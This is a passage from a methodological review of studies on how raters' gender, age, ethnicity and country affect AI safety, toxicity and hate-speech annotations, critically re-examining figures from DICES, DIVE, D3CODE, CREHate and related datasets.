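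The nine White men agreed with each other at an alpha of 0.218 and with everyone else at 0.173, so their index of 1.26 comes from a difference of less than 0.05. Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute the group's cohesion to its leaning towards "safe", which these men chose nearly three times as often as "unsafe". This can only be part of the explanation, because alpha discounts agreement expected from a shared leaning. Alpha would be higher if all nine men were about equally lenient while other groups mixed strict and lenient people. If so, replacing two of the nine with strict raters could have changed the result.

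The index for Asian women may be low simply because DICES-350 puts East and South Asian raters into one category. Homan and colleagues found that these two groups differed from White raters in opposite directions. If the nine Asian women included some of each, one wouldn't expect them to agree.

How cohesive a group appears also depends on the agreement measure. White raters were among the least cohesive groups by alpha, but Aroyo and colleagues found that they were the most cohesive by the fraction of raters who chose the most popular answer. Unlike alpha, that measure doesn't discount a shared preference for "safe".

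The absence of an age effect in GRASP also doesn't contradict the clear age trend that Homan and colleagues found, because measures of agreement can miss a difference in overall strictness. Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend prioritising diversity in ethnicity and gender over age for this task, because the highest index came from a combination of ethnicity and gender. This is a questionable basis for recruiting, because the index varies more by chance in small groups, so an attribute that splits the raters into many small groups will tend to produce a higher maximum.

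### A weak demographic signal

Xu and colleagues compared DICES-350 with four other data sets by predicting ratings from raters' attributes. They used ridge regression, which shrinks uncertain effects towards zero. The largest demographic coefficient was 0.56 in DICES-350 (for ethnicity) and between 1.35 and 2.53 in the others. They describe the demographic signal in DICES-350 as weak and suggest that harmfulness is complex to judge.

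This is a rough comparison. Raters in DICES chose among three answers, and a coefficient can be smaller because the scale is shorter. Xu and colleagues also kept the 19 excluded raters. The ethnic categories in DICES-350 combine East and South Asian raters, so the largest contrasts that Homan and colleagues found may have cancelled out.

Even so, most of the group effects above should be weak predictors of how strict a particular rater is. The estimates of Homan and colleagues imply that a randomly chosen woman would be stricter than a randomly chosen man about 57 per cent of the time, and a Black rater stricter than a White rater about 54 per cent of the time. The gap between South Asian and White raters is an exception, with the South Asian rater stricter about 81 per cent of the time. Across eight data sets, including DICES-990 and DIVE, Saakyan and colleagues found that accounting for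 demographics reduced the rater variance by about 5 per cent on average.

### Generated images in DIVE

DIVE had many more raters per demographic group. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024) first reported results from about 1,000 images and 630 raters. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) reported the same main group differences. It defined 30 intersectional groups from two genders, three age bands (18 to 27, 28 to 43, and 44 or older) and five ethnicities (White, Black, Latine, South Asian and East Asian). The researchers recruited 23 to 25 people for each group through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and had 637 raters left after attention checks.

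The raters judged 1,000 images together with the prompts that had produced them, such as "police brutality". All came from a public challenge in which people tried to get image generators to produce unsafe images. Each rater saw about 50 images and rated on a five-point scale how harmful they found each one and how harmful they thought others would find it. Every image received about 32 ratings, or roughly one from each intersectional group. This spreads the ratings evenly, but usually only one person represents a group such as Black women under 28 on any given image, and her objection doesn't show whether others in the group would object.

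When raters were asked about harm to themselves, women gave a higher score than men with a probability of 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. Black raters scored higher than White raters with a probability of 0.57, the largest gap between any two ethnic groups. The probability was 0.503 for the youngest and oldest raters. When raters were asked about harm to others, these probabilities fell to 0.52, 0.53 and 0.502 respectively. Women and men, or Black and White raters, thus seem to agree more about what other people would mind than about what they mind themselves, so the size of the demographic difference a developer finds will depend partly on how the question is worded.

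Rastogi and colleagues report that all these differences are statistically significant. Their tests adjust for the other attributes and the topic of the image, but the paper doesn't mention adjusting for the fact that each person gave about 50 ratings. Strictness accounts for 27 per cent of the disagreement about an image in DIVE, so the formula from the POPQUORN example implies standard errors nearly four times as large as they would be if ratings were independent. On that rough calculation, the differences in harm to self by gender and ethnicity are still about four standard errors from zero, and those in harm to others are less than two. The age difference is smaller than its standard error even if all ratings are independent. Saakyan and colleagues' model of DIVE gives some reassurance about the larger gaps, because it has a baseline for each rater and demographics significantly improved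 its fit.

Small average gaps can change which images a panel flags. Rastogi and colleagues repeatedly drew five ratings of each image from one group and five from everyone else, and averaged each set. They then counted the images that the group would usually flag and the others would usually pass. Among the 450 images chosen for possible bias or stereotyping, Black, Latine and South Asian raters each flagged 24 to 28 that the rest passed, or about 5 to 6 per cent. White raters passed 17 that the rest flagged. Women flagged 9 to 14 images that men passed in each of the three categories (bias, violence and sexually explicit content).

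### The groups that stand out change between data sets

Rastogi and colleagues also calculated the group association index, which allows comparison with DICES. In the table, one asterisk marks a result that is significant before correction for multiple tests, and two mark a result that remains significant after correction.

| Group | DICES-350 | DIVE |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.92 | 1.04* |
| Men | 1.07 | 0.98 |
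| Black raters | 1.06 | 1.12** |
| Latine raters | 1.14* | 0.99 |
| White raters | 0.91 | 1.06* |
| White men | 1.26** | 1.02 |
| White women | 0.75* | 1.14* |
| Black women | 1.13* | 1.12* |
| Latine women | 1.20* | 1.03 |

Black women have nearly the same index in both data sets, although neither value is significant after the correction. White men were the only group that stood out reliably in DICES, but they do not stand out in DIVE. White women agree less with each other than with outsiders in DICES, but more in DIVE. People may divide along different lines when they rate images than when they rate conversations. But several DICES groups are so small that their results could also be due to the particular people recruited.

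In DIVE, the index is highest for young Black raters, at 1.39 for those under 28 and 1.30 for those aged 28 to 43, and both values remain significant after the correction. For Black raters aged 44 or older, it is 1.06. A developer who balanced a panel on age and ethnicity separately could meet both quotas without recruiting any young Black raters. Each of the two younger groups has around 40 members, so the result is less likely to depend on a few individuals than the one for White men in DICES, though only about two of them rated each image. Rastogi and colleagues found no significant index for any combination of gender and age.

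Neither data set measures how large group differences would be in ordinary use. People wrote the DICES conversations to provoke the chatbot. For DIVE, Rastogi and colleagues prioritized images on which earlier judges had split most evenly. Most everyday replies and images are probably harmless to nearly everyone, so groups would differ little on them, and the gaps in these data sets would overstate the average gap across a product's normal output. The gaps are more relevant to borderline cases, where the choice of panel can decide the label.

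The raters also came from only three countries. Those in DICES-350 all lived in the United States, those in DICES-990 in the United States or India, and those in DIVE in the United States or Britain. A finding about young Black raters in DIVE may therefore not hold for people of the same age and ethnicity in Lagos or São Paulo.

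## Age, gender and ethnicity in hate-speech and toxicity labels

Hate-speech and toxicity datasets usually have only about five ratings per comment, far fewer than DICES and DIVE, but they cover many more comments and raters. With thousands of raters, researchers can get good estimates of how strict each group is on average. Because many comments insult a particular group, they can also test whether raters react more strongly when that group is their own.

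### Attributes and experiences in the Kumar data

Kumar and colleagues recruited 17,280 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rate sets of 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. They used regression to relate the number of comments that a rater called at least "moderately toxic" to the rater's attributes, experiences and opinions. Each odds ratio below is adjusted for the other factors.

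| Raters | Compared with | Odds ratio | A 30% chance of "toxic" becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 | 41% |
| Aged 18 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.24 | 35% |
| Aged 25 to 34 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.23 | 34% |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Non-minority | 1.13 | 33% |
| Women | Men | 0.95 (not significant) | 29% |
| Parents | Non-parents | 1.33 | 36% |
| Religion very important | Religion not important | 1.84 | 44% |
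| Have been a target of toxic content | Have not | 1.48 | 39% |
| Have witnessed toxic content | Have not | 0.78 | 25% |

Raters over 44 did not differ significantly from those aged 35 to 44.

Most people who have been a target have presumably also witnessed toxic content, so both of the last two ratios apply to them. Their product is 1.16, so targets are only slightly stricter than people who have never come across toxic content. The larger contrast is between targets and people who have only seen others attacked. Kumar and colleagues suggest that targets empathise with other victims and that witnesses become desensitised. For targets, strictness could also be the cause of the reported experience. Participants answered these questions after rating the comments, and someone who counts mild rudeness as toxic will remember receiving more toxic messages. That can't explain why witnesses are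 more lenient, because it would make strict raters report witnessing more toxic content.

The lack of a rater baseline, which undermined the POPQUORN differences, probably matters less in this regression. Kumar and colleagues used a quasi-binomial model, which widens the standard errors when raters differ by more than chance would produce. The small gap between women and men was not highly significant, as it would have been if the model had treated the hundreds of thousands of ratings as independent. The study also had far more raters than POPQUORN. On a rough calculation that allows for 20 ratings per person, the gap between LGBTQ+ and other raters is about 20 standard errors from zero, and the gap between minority and other raters is about six.

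These gaps are still of little use for predicting an individual rater's strictness. If strictness accounts for about a quarter of the disagreement about a comment, as it does in DIVE and D3CODE, LGBTQ+ status would explain roughly 3 per cent of the variation in strictness, minority status less than half a per cent, and gender almost nothing. The importance of religion to the rater would explain about 6 per cent, more than age, gender and minority status together.

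Kumar and colleagues also compared groups with individuals by adjusting Perspective's threshold, the score above which a site hides a comment. With one threshold for everyone, the filter matched participants' wishes about what to see with an accuracy of 0.37. Separate thresholds for demographic groups changed the accuracy by −3 to 21 per cent, depending on the attribute. Personal thresholds raised it by 86 per cent, to 0.68. Individuals probably differ more than groups do, but this comparison exaggerates the contrast. Judging by the published figures, a filter that hid nothing would have been right about 65 per cent of the time. The paper also doesn't mention testing the personal thresholds on comments other than those used to choose them.

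### African American and LGBTQ rater pools

Kumar and colleagues averaged over all kinds of comments, so their ratio for LGBTQ+ raters could reflect general strictness or a strong reaction to comments about LGBTQ+ people. Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) chose the comments for *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* with this question in mind. Of their 25,500 comments from news sites, a third mentioned African Americans, a third LGBTQ people and a third neither. Each comment received five ratings from each of three pools, made up of African Americans, LGBTQ people and people in neither group. All the raters were Americans aged 18 to 35.

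The odds ratios below compare each of the two identity pools with the outside pool. A ratio above 1 means the identity pool was more likely to apply the label.

| Label | African American pool | LGBTQ pool |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Identity attack | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| Insult | 0.94 | 1.08 |
| Profanity | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| Threat | 1.40 | 1.22 |

Goyal and colleagues report that every difference is statistically significant except the one between the African American and outside pools on toxicity, though most are tiny. The differences for threats are larger in relative terms, but the pools' average threat ratings differed by a point or more on fewer than 1 per cent of the comments.

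The significance tests are also unreliable. Goyal and colleagues describe hundreds of raters who produced 382,500 ratings, so a typical rater must have judged several hundred comments. Their model has far too few parameters to include a baseline for each rater. Even if there were 900 raters, and strictness again accounted for a quarter of the disagreement, the published standard errors would be about ten times too small. None of the differences in the table would be significant after correcting for this.

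Two groups of raters can have similar average ratings and still disagree about particular comments. On about 12 per cent of comments, an identity pool's average toxicity rating differed from the outside pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale, and the identity pool was harsher about as often as it was milder. One commenter wrote sarcastically that a suspect was "not brown enough" to be called a terrorist. All five outside raters called this toxic, but none of the African American raters did. Another commenter remarked that a news story had failed to mention that the killer was black and the victims white. All five African American raters called this toxic, but none of the outside raters did. African American raters may have recognised the first comment as an attack on racism and the second as an insinuation. If so, belonging to the group a comment describes makes people milder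 about some comments and harsher about others, which a comparison of average strictness would not show. However, these are two of the most extreme cases among 25,500 comments, so chance probably contributed to such clean splits.

Goyal and colleagues recommend using raters from the relevant group for comments about identity. Of the comments on which the pools' average ratings differed by at least one point, 71 per cent mentioned an identity, compared with about 50 per cent of those on which the averages were equal. But about two-thirds of all the comments mentioned an identity by design, so 71 per cent is only slightly above average. Comments about identity may also divide people within a pool, so two panels of five from the same pool might differ by a point on them nearly as often as panels from different pools do. Goyal and colleagues have published the individual ratings, so someone could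 check this by randomly splitting raters from the same pool.

### Separating strictness from reactions to one's own group

Two pools of raters can label comments differently because one is stricter overall or because they react differently to certain comments. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, separated the two causes by comparing how the same people rated comments about different groups. They used the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in which 10,000 raters judged 50,000 social media comments. Raters answered ten questions about each comment, on topics such as disrespect, insult, dehumanisation and violence, and recorded which groups it targeted.

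Item response theory comes from fields such as educational testing, where a mark depends on the essay, the question and the examiner. In the version that Sachdeva and colleagues used, the choice between two neighbouring answers follows this equation:

log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k

Here p_k is the probability that a rater chooses answer k, p_(k−1) is the probability of the next milder answer, and θ_n is the comment's hatefulness. The term δ_i reflects how extreme the question is, since a comment has to be worse to score highly on genocide than on disrespect. The term τ_k accounts for some answers being rarer than others. The term α_j is higher for raters who need a more hateful comment before they choose a harsher answer. Sachdeva and colleagues call α_j "severity", which is confusing because strict raters have low values.

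If the other terms add up to 0.5, a rater with an α_j of −0.5 has a 73 per cent chance of choosing the harsher of two neighbouring answers (odds of e¹, or about 2.7 to 1). A rater with an α_j of 0.5 has a 50 per cent chance.

Sachdeva and colleagues tested whether raters were stricter about some targets by fitting the model twice on a common scale, once to comments targeting Black people and once to comments targeting white people. This gave each rater two values of α_j. Subtracting one from the other cancelled out general strictness, so a rater who was equally strict about both sets of comments would have a difference of zero.

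They could calculate this difference for 4,276 Black and white raters. For the median Black rater, the odds of giving a harsher answer were 1.42 times as high when the target was Black as when the target was white, for equally hateful comments. This would raise a 50 per cent chance to 59 per cent. For the median white rater the ratio was 0.97, which is almost no difference. Krippendorff's alpha was similar among Black raters, among white raters and in the whole corpus, so comparing agreement within the groups would not have revealed this difference.

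Many raters in both groups leaned the opposite way from their group's median. Some of that spread must be noise, because on average these raters had judged at most about six relevant comments each, fewer than two of which targeted white people. Sachdeva and colleagues gave each rater a separate adjustment for each target group, and most of these adjustments were not significantly different from zero.

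They also fitted a model with an adjustment for each of 64 combinations of the rater's and the target's racial identity. White, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern raters were significantly stricter about comments that targeted their own group. Latinx raters were not, although the corpus contains many of their ratings. The p-values in this model are probably too small, because it has no term for one person's reaction to one comment. A rater offended by a comment will tend to answer several of the ten questions more harshly, and the model treats those answers as separate evidence. The comparison between Black and white raters doesn't have this problem, because it uses a single number per person.

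### Gender in six data sets

Gender made no significant difference to overall toxicity ratings in the Kumar data. Biester, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks*, looked for gender differences in four other kinds of judgement: the emotions in news headlines, the similarity of words, the sentiment of short texts, and whether a writer was committed to a claim. They compared the distributions of women's and men's ratings and measured how well raters agreed within and between genders. They tested for differences between the distributions by shuffling the gender labels among raters, much as in the GRASP analysis.

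Biester and colleagues found one significant gender difference across four tasks: men gave more intermediate ratings of sentiment, such as "somewhat positive". Some of the null results are more informative than others. Only three women and three men rated the headlines, and there are ten ways to split six people into two groups of three, so even the largest possible gender difference would arise by chance one time in ten. The word task had 353 raters, and some of its word pairs reflected associations typical of women or of men, so a gender difference was more likely to appear. The researchers warn against generalising to other tasks, and none of the four involved toxicity or hate speech, where a comment may insult the rater.

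Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, analysed English and Spanish tweets from EXIST 2024, a competition in detecting sexism. Six people had labelled each tweet as sexist or not, and the analysis included about 650 raters. In an ordinary regression, women were slightly more likely than men to label a tweet sexist (p < 0.001). The difference was no longer significant when the regression included a separate baseline for each rater and each tweet.

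As in POPQUORN, adding the baselines changed the apparent strength of the evidence more than the size of the gap between women and men. The odds ratio for women was 1.02 without the baselines and 1.06 with them. In the model with baselines, the standard deviation of individual strictness was more than 40 times as large as the gender gap. The differences between age bands were also no longer significant.

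Some ethnic differences remained. Compared with white raters, Black raters had 5.50 times the odds of labelling a given tweet sexist, and Latino raters had 0.46 times the odds. Averaged over all tweets, the ratio of 5.50 falls to about 1.6, because most tweets in this model are so clearly sexist or so clearly harmless that the difference barely changes the label. The ratio of 5.50 also compares Black and white raters who live in the same region. The model has a separate ratio of 0.06 for raters in Africa compared with Europe, so a Black rater in Africa would label fewer tweets sexist than an otherwise similar white rater in Europe. It would therefore be misleading to say that Black raters are stricter in general.

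### What the 8 per cent measures

Mohammadi and colleagues state in their abstract that demographic factors account for 8 per cent of the variance in labels. In the body they attribute the 8 per cent to "demographic variables and residual error". The variances they report allow us to reconstruct the figure:

| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 33.72 | 79% |
| Raters | 5.54 | 13% |
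| Language | 0.30 | 1% |
| Residual | 3.29 | 8% |

The first three rows add up to 92.3 per cent, the figure Mohammadi and colleagues give for the tweet, rater and language baselines together. The rest, about 8 per cent, is the residual, which in a logistic model has a variance of π²/3, or 3.29, whatever the data. The calculation doesn't include the demographic terms, so the 8 per cent is neither an estimate of the share due to demographics nor an upper limit on it. The relevant figure would be the fall in rater variance when the demographic terms are added.

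Mohammadi and colleagues also conclude that the content of the tweet matters most, which is true of the labels as a whole because some tweets are sexist and others aren't. But the 79 per cent of variance that comes from differences between tweets doesn't contribute to disagreement about the same tweet. Raters' strictness makes up 63 per cent of the variance that does (5.54 out of 8.83). The exact percentages are uncertain because Mohammadi and colleagues gave more weight to ratings from rare demographic groups, which may have affected these variances.

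### How general is the in-group effect?

Differences between groups of raters are plausibly small for toxicity in general and larger when some raters are in-group, meaning that they belong to the group an item targets or describes. The best evidence for this comes from Sachdeva and colleagues, who compared the same people's ratings of different targets. In the data from Goyal and colleagues, both identity pools differ slightly more from the outside pool on identity attacks than on toxicity. This fits the pattern, but the differences are too small and uncertain to add much support.

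Three other results don't fit this pattern. LGBTQ+ raters in the Kumar data had higher odds of reporting every category of toxic content, and the increase was largest for threats (odds ratio 1.87), not identity attacks, so they seem to be stricter in general. Women were not clearly stricter than men about sexist tweets, although those tweets are about women much more often than the average comment is. The effect was also missing among Latinx raters.

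Sachdeva and colleagues also found that women tended more than men to rate comments targeting Black people more harshly than comments targeting white people, as did queer raters compared with straight ones. Differences by political ideology were statistically clearer than those by race. Being Black was only weakly correlated with these other attributes, so it probably doesn't explain these differences. Part of the apparent in-group effect may therefore come from attitudes to racism that many people outside the group share.

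There is fairly good evidence that Black raters respond moderately more strongly to hate speech against Black people, though individuals vary a great deal. The evidence doesn't support a rule that every group is stricter about content concerning itself. Where the effect exists, it is mostly part of the rater-by-item variance, so the share of rater variance explained by demographics would largely exclude it.

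### Why the results differ

The odds ratio for LGBTQ raters is 1.64 in Kumar and colleagues' data and 1.04 in Goyal and colleagues' data, although both refer to toxicity. Differences in recruitment may explain much of this gap. Goyal and colleagues used a company that gave candidates 50 practice questions, explained their mistakes and selected the most accurate. This process favours people who already share the intended standard and trains the rest to apply it, which would reduce differences between groups. Kumar and colleagues instead asked participants to describe their own definitions of toxic content.

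The survey *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* describes a distinction that Röttger and colleagues drew in 2022 between prescriptive and descriptive instructions. Prescriptive instructions ask raters to apply a specified policy and discourage personal views, whereas descriptive instructions encourage personal views. Differences between demographic groups would probably be larger under descriptive instructions, even with the same raters and comments.

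Whether women and men disagree also depends on what they are asked. Sachdeva and colleagues describe a comment saying that women don't need to be funny because they can have sex without it. Women rated it as significantly more disrespectful, insulting and humiliating than men did, but both generally agreed that it wasn't hate speech. EXIST raters judged whether a tweet expressed content related to sexism. Women and men might agree on that and still differ over how offensive the tweet is.

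Broad demographic categories can hide differences that cancel out. Kumar and colleagues grouped all racial and ethnic minorities together and found a ratio of only 1.13. In the sexism data, Black and Latino raters differed from white raters in opposite directions, so combining them would have made both differences look smaller.

Each comment in the Kumar data had five raters, and about 16 per cent of all raters were LGBTQ+. If raters were assigned at random, about 42 per cent of comments had no LGBTQ+ rater, and most of the others had only one. With so few ratings per comment, analysts can use the data to show that LGBTQ+ raters are stricter on average, but not to identify which comments they object to as a group.

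Wan, Kim and Kang (2023), in *Everyone's Voice Matters*, trained a language model to predict how much raters would disagree about a text, using five data sets that included offensive posts and moral dilemmas. Adding the raters' demographics improved the predictions. This can be consistent with the small differences between groups, because a profile such as a liberal white woman aged 32 may match only one or two raters in a data set. The model could then have learned how those particular people tend to rate.

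## Country and culture

Most of the toxicity and hate-speech ratings discussed so far came from Americans. To measure the effect of country, researchers need people in many countries to rate the same items. Two teams have collected such ratings for comments in English.

### Eight regions rate the same comments

For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate how offensive online comments were, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely). They grouped the countries into eight regions, such as Latin America and the Sinosphere (China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam), with more than 500 raters in each. Men, women and people aged 30 or under could each make up at most 60 per cent of a region's raters. All raters said they read and wrote English well. Each person rated 40 of the 4,554 comments, and every comment received at least three ratings from every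 region. The researchers picked half the comments because earlier raters had tended to disagree about them, and another 40 per cent because they mentioned a gender, sexual orientation or religion.

Davani, Díaz and colleagues, in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, compared the regions' average ratings. The Arab region (1.19) and Latin America (1.13) had the highest averages, and Oceania and the Sinosphere (both 0.80) the lowest. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly. The differences remained after separate adjustments for age, gender and self-rated socio-economic status. They were somewhat smaller among the half of raters who received a definition of extremely offensive language, so part of the variation may come from different ideas of what "offensive" means.

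In the same analysis, differences between individuals accounted for 39.5 per cent of the variance, differences between countries for 2.9 per cent and differences between regions for 0.7 per cent. Country and region together therefore make up about 8 per cent of the variation between raters (3.6 out of 43.1). The variances that Saakyan and colleagues report for D3CODE imply a lower share for individuals, 22 per cent, but in both analyses raters vary far more within countries than between them.

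Region contributes less to disagreement than country because countries in the same region can differ widely. Chinese raters averaged below 0.6, the lowest of any country and well below the Sinosphere's average. Davani and colleagues suspect this is partly due to who took part, since two-thirds of the Chinese raters were between 30 and 50, a much larger share than elsewhere.

People in the same region agreed only slightly more with each other than with outsiders. Davani and colleagues measured this with the group association index from GRASP, where 1.00 means no difference. The index was highest for Sub-Saharan Africa (1.36), North America (1.31) and Western Europe (1.22), and lowest for the Sinosphere (1.00). Agreement was low everywhere. For example, North Americans agreed with each other at 0.14 and with everyone else at 0.11, on a scale where 0 is chance.

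The paper also lists comments that most raters found offensive in four of the eight regions but not in the other four. For example, most raters in the Arab region, Latin America, North America and Oceania found a comment about transgender athletes offensive. These four regions have no obvious common feature, and chance may explain the split. Even if exactly half of the people in every region found a comment offensive, the majorities in eight small regional panels would split 4–4 or 5–3 about 71 per cent of the time.

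Difficulties with English could also be mistaken for cultural differences. Raters in North America, Oceania and Western Europe said they didn't understand the comment in about 6 per cent of cases, compared with 2 to 4 per cent elsewhere. One would expect the opposite if raters simply reported difficulties with English. Some raters elsewhere may have guessed rather than admit confusion, and their guesses would then count as cultural disagreement.

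### Five English-speaking countries

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, built CREHate, a dataset of 1,580 posts. They took 980 from an existing, mostly American collection and gathered 150 each from Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa. Five raters from each of these countries and five from the United States labelled each post as hate or not, after reading a definition and examples. Each rater was a national of the country they represented and had spent most of their life there.

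The majority labels of all five countries matched on 56.2 per cent of the posts. Pairs of countries matched on 78.8 per cent on average, ranging from 83.7 per cent for Australia and Britain to 74.0 per cent for Singapore and South Africa.

Some of this disagreement would occur between any two panels of five. To measure how much, Lee and colleagues repeatedly drew two random groups of five from each post's 25 ratings, ignoring country, and compared the groups' majority labels. Pairs of countries agreed less than the random groups, by 2.58 standard deviations on average. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small in absolute terms. With 1,580 posts, one standard deviation is at most about one percentage point, so the random groups agreed on at most about 81.4 per cent of the posts. At least 18 of the 21 percentage points of disagreement between the average pair of countries would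 therefore have appeared without any effect of country.

The effect is larger for particular pairs. Agreement between raters from Singapore and South Africa was about seven percentage points lower than between random groups, while agreement between raters from Australia and Britain was slightly higher. Countries with more similar cultural norms, measured by a standard index, tended to agree more (a correlation of −0.66 between cultural distance and agreement), but this correlation is based on ten pairs from only five countries. The raters also came from different platforms. Those from Singapore, whose labels differed most from the others, came from Tictag, those from the United States came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, and the rest came from Prolific.

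### How countries become cultural zones

Saakyan and colleagues asked whether culture matters after accounting for age, gender and ethnicity. Their search found 1,062 candidate records but only eight data sets that reported both demographics and some form of geographic background.

To group countries by culture, they used a map by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, based on the World Values Survey. The map gives each country two scores. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular ones. The other runs from survival values, such as economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and political participation. Countries with similar scores and a related history or religion form a zone. The zones don't always follow geography. For example, the Philippines is in the "Latin America" zone.

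The two scores explain over 70 per cent of the variation between countries in the survey, but this figure doesn't cover variation between people. The analysis used none of the raters' own survey answers. Everyone from Brazil gets the same zone, however traditional or secular they are. Where a data set offered a choice, Saakyan and colleagues assigned raters by country of birth or longest residence, because a recent immigrant may not have adopted local norms and some crowdworkers may report whichever nationality pays best.

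They then added demographics, cultural zones or both to the model with a baseline for each rater and each item. The percentages below are reductions in rater variance, and an asterisk marks a significant improvement in model fit after correction for multiple tests.

| Data set | Where raters came from | Demographics | Cultural zone | Zone added to demographics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | UK and US residents born in 50 countries | 8.9* | 2.6* | −0.3 |
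| CulturalFrames (stereotypes in generated images) | 10 countries | 4.4 | 18.4* | 18.5* |
| PRISM (safety of the rater's own chatbot conversations) | 69 countries of birth | 2.7* | 1.4* | 1.1* |
| DICES-990 | US and India | 7.4* | 7.6* | 6.5* |
| NLPositionality | 16 countries, 97% of raters in one zone | 10.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| D3CODE | 21 countries | 0.8* | 5.2* | 4.8* |
| CREHate | 5 countries | 5.6* | 0.4 | 1.1* |
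| Severity (how upsetting types of harmful content are) | 8 countries | 1.6* | 3.3* | 3.2* |
| Average | | 5.25 | 5.08 | 4.64 |

Adding culture to demographics improved the fit in six of the eight data sets. On average, each explained about 5 per cent of the rater variance, and together they explained about 10 per cent.

Without CulturalFrames, the average for culture falls from 5.1 to 3.2 per cent. Culture is also hardest to isolate in this data set, because raters from each culture judged a separate set of images. If the images for one country contained more stereotypes, its raters would look stricter. PRISM has a similar problem, since each person rated only their own conversations.

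In DIVE, culture explains nothing beyond what demographics already explain. All the raters lived in Britain or the United States, so country of birth probably overlaps with ethnicity. In DICES-990, by contrast, living in India rather than the United States explains a further 6.5 per cent of the rater variance after accounting for ethnicity, age and gender. This estimate comes from a new model, as the one that Homan and colleagues fitted had no term for country. The Indian raters were all of one ethnicity, so the estimate depends on how many South Asian raters lived in the United States.

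The low figure for CREHate seems to result from how the zones group the countries. The five countries fall into only two zones, and Singapore and South Africa, which agreed least with each other, share one. Saakyan and colleagues also grouped countries more simply, by whether each of the two value scores was above or below zero. This separated Singapore and South Africa, and the reduction rose from 0.4 to 2.3 per cent. Singaporean raters were harsher than those from the three other countries and South African raters were slightly milder, so combining the two had nearly cancelled these differences.

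### Gender and age gaps that change with culture

In D3CODE, the largest gap between zones is 0.49 points, between the African-Islamic and Confucian zones. Given how much individuals vary, a random rater from the African-Islamic zone would be stricter than one from the Confucian zone about 71 per cent of the time.

The gap between women and men in D3CODE is only 0.03 points overall, but it differs between cultures. Women's ratings were 0.26 points higher than men's in the English-speaking zone, 0.28 points lower in the Confucian zone, and almost the same in the African-Islamic zone. The effect of age also varies. Raters over 50 were slightly milder than those under 30 in the English-speaking zone but 0.33 points harsher in the African-Islamic zone. A developer therefore can't assume that an American finding about women or older people applies elsewhere.

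The reversal in the Confucian zone calls for caution. Women made up 63 per cent of the Chinese raters but 30 per cent of the Japanese raters, so the low ratings from China would pull down the women's average more than the men's. D3CODE was the only data set in which culture significantly changed the effects of demographics. Saakyan and colleagues point out that D3CODE has the most ratings and is the only one that balanced age and gender within each zone, so the others may have been unable to detect such effects.

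### Items that only one culture finds unsafe

Saakyan and colleagues used the four quadrants formed by the two value scores to identify which items divide cultures, which a model of strictness can't do. The quadrants are secular and self-expression (I), secular and survival (II), traditional and survival (III), and traditional and self-expression (IV). They call an item culturally sensitive if exactly one quadrant would judge it unsafe. About 10 per cent of items met this definition.

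The procedure has several steps:

1. It counts a rating as unsafe if it is above the lowest point on the scale, so "slightly offensive" is enough. The Severity data set has a higher cut-off.
2. It ignores a quadrant with fewer than three ratings of the item, or one whose raters are all of the same gender or age group. In some data sets it also requires more than one ethnicity.
3. From the remaining ratings, it estimates H, the probability that most people in the quadrant would call the item unsafe. It starts by assuming that every rate from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely.
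4. It multiplies H for one quadrant by (1 − H) for each of the others, and flags the item if the result is above 0.5.

Suppose that only two quadrants have enough ratings, with three each. All three raters in one quadrant say "unsafe", so H is 0.94. Only one rater in the other does, so H is 0.31. The score is 0.94 × 0.69, or about 0.64, so the procedure flags the item. If the other two raters in the second quadrant had also said "unsafe", all six would have agreed.

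Panels this small will often differ by chance. If half of the people in both quadrants would call an item unsafe, the procedure would flag it 22 per cent of the time, even though the quadrants don't differ. If a quarter would, the rate would be about 15 per cent. With three quadrants, the corresponding rates are 6 and 10 per cent. Larger panels reduce these errors for items with a clear majority but not for evenly divided ones. D3CODE contains many evenly divided comments by design, and counting every non-zero rating as unsafe may add more. Quadrant I, for example, judged 48 per cent of the comments unsafe.

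The obvious check is to shuffle the raters between quadrants, rerun the procedure and count how many items it still flags. Saakyan and colleagues vary the thresholds in a sensitivity analysis, but they don't describe a shuffled baseline like the one Lee and colleagues used for CREHate. Without one, we can't tell how much of the 10 per cent reflects culture. The average rate also falls to 3.4 per cent if the score must exceed 0.7 instead of 0.5, and to 1.4 per cent if it must exceed 0.8.

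In DICES-990, Indian raters alone found 107 conversations unsafe, and American raters alone found 23 unsafe. Chance is unlikely to explain all of this difference, because random errors should have been more evenly distributed. But one would also expect this pattern if Indian raters were stricter in general, without any special reaction to the content of those conversations.

Disagreements on some individual comments look more clearly cultural. All five raters from quadrant IV found a comment attacking the Roman Catholic Church offensive, and none of the eight from quadrant I did. If the five "offensive" ratings had been assigned at random among the 13 raters, all five would have fallen in quadrant IV about once in 1,300 tries. But with more than 4,000 comments, one or two splits like this could occur by chance.

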